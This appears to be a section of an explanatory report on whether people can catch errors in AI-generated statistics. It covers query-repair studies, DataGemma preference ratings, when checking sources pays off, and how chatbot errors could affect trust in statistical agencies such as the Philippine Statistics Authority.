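For statistics, the results for particular errors matter more than the averages. When a query used the wrong function to combine values, such as a sum instead of an average, or left the function out, participants repaired only 25 percent of queries without help and 28 percent with step-by-step explanations. When a query used the wrong column, they repaired 58 percent with or without explanations. A wrong column often has a name that doesn't fit the question, while a wrong calculation may look reasonable until someone works through it.

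Every query in this study was wrong, so the study measures how well people repair queries but can't measure whether they trust the right ones. A person who rejected every query without reading it would have been right each time. A test of trust would mix right and wrong queries and ask people which results they would use. The queries also came from older models, and the mostly silent errors of current models may be harder for a person to notice.

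### Why people preferred DataGemma's answers

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also asked people to judge DataGemma, the Google models that look up statistics in Data Commons. The raters knew nothing about the project beforehand. They saw two answers side by side, one from a system with access to the database and one from a model without it, and chose which they preferred.

| Design | Smaller model | Larger model |
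|---|---|---|
| Interleaved, with the database's figure shown beside the model's own | 62% of 101 answers | 76% of 101 answers |
| Tables first, only where the answer used the tables | 92% of 24 answers | 100% of 29 answers |

These figures show that people liked the answers with data, but not that they could tell whether the data were right. In the interleaved design, the database's figure was correct for only about 58 percent of the statistics the graders checked. A rater who always chose the answer with more numbers would have given the answers with data a high preference score while accepting every wrong figure.

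Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed that training had made the interleaved models write more statistics than the original ones, and that raters seemed to prefer answers with statistics. Only the interleaved answers had footnotes. The raters may have responded to the numbers, the footnotes or the rest of the text, and a single choice between two answers isn't enough to separate these effects.

The 92 and 100 percent figures apply to even fewer cases, because they leave out the roughly three quarters of questions for which the tables-first system gave no statistics from the database. They are good evidence that people want statistics when a system can find them. To measure calibration, the researchers would have had to show some raters a right figure and others a wrong one, with the same footnote, and ask whether they would use the figure.

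### When checking is worth the effort

Showing the source of a number can be worthwhile even if some readers ignore it. Without a source, a careful reader has to check the number from scratch, and a reader who suspects an error has no way to prove it. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. In 11 cases, a participant reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these the participant had checked a source.

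When these participants had sources, they checked them in 64 percent of cases, much more often than the people in the online experiment. They knew researchers were watching, and half of the session was about ways to question ChatGPT's answers. People can evidently check sources when they have a reason to, but most don't under ordinary conditions.

Skipping the check is often sensible. Suppose a wrong number would cause a reader an hour of extra work, and one answer in ten is wrong. If checking always caught the error, it would save an average of six minutes per answer, so a five-minute check would be worthwhile but a seven-minute check would not. A 20 percent reduction in checking time, like SymGen's, would shorten the seven-minute check to 5.6 minutes and make it worthwhile.

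As systems improve, checking becomes harder to justify. If only one answer in a hundred were wrong, checking would save an average of only 36 seconds, so even a one-minute check would take more time than it saved. Readers would then be less likely to check the few answers that were still wrong. A system could make checking quick enough to be worthwhile by putting the important details next to the number. "5.7 percent (Philippines, real GDP growth, 2024)" takes a second or two to compare with the question, while a link to a database may take minutes to follow.

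Showing a number's source is likely to do more good in a newspaper or a government report than in a chat, because more people see the same number. If each of 20 readers independently had a 10 percent chance of checking a number in a published report, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one of them checked it. That reader could report an error and help all the others. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the chance stays at 10 percent, and a correction helps only one person.

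For readers who don't check the source, a source mark works only as a signal of quality. That signal is useful if marked numbers are right more often than unmarked ones, but it misleads readers when a system can attach a respectable name to any figure. Developers can test this before release, without studying users, by comparing the error rates of marked and unmarked numbers.

### Trust in the agency behind the number

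How readers judge a number can also affect the institution that published the data. In July 2026 the OECD wrote that there was as yet "no clear empirical answer" on how AI affects trust in official statistics, and that the effect could go either way. Chatbots may raise trust by putting statistics into plain language that people find easier to use. They may also lower it by separating a figure from the institution that produced it, because readers who can't see who is behind a number have one less reason to believe it.

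The experiments with links and citations don't settle this, because the researchers asked people about an answer, not about a statistical agency. Naming the agency would restore the connection between the number and its source, but it could also harm the agency's reputation. For example, a chatbot might retrieve nominal growth by mistake and write that the Philippine economy grew by 8.7 percent, "according to the Philippine Statistics Authority". A reader who later learns that real growth was 5.7 percent may blame the authority for an error in the chatbot's query.
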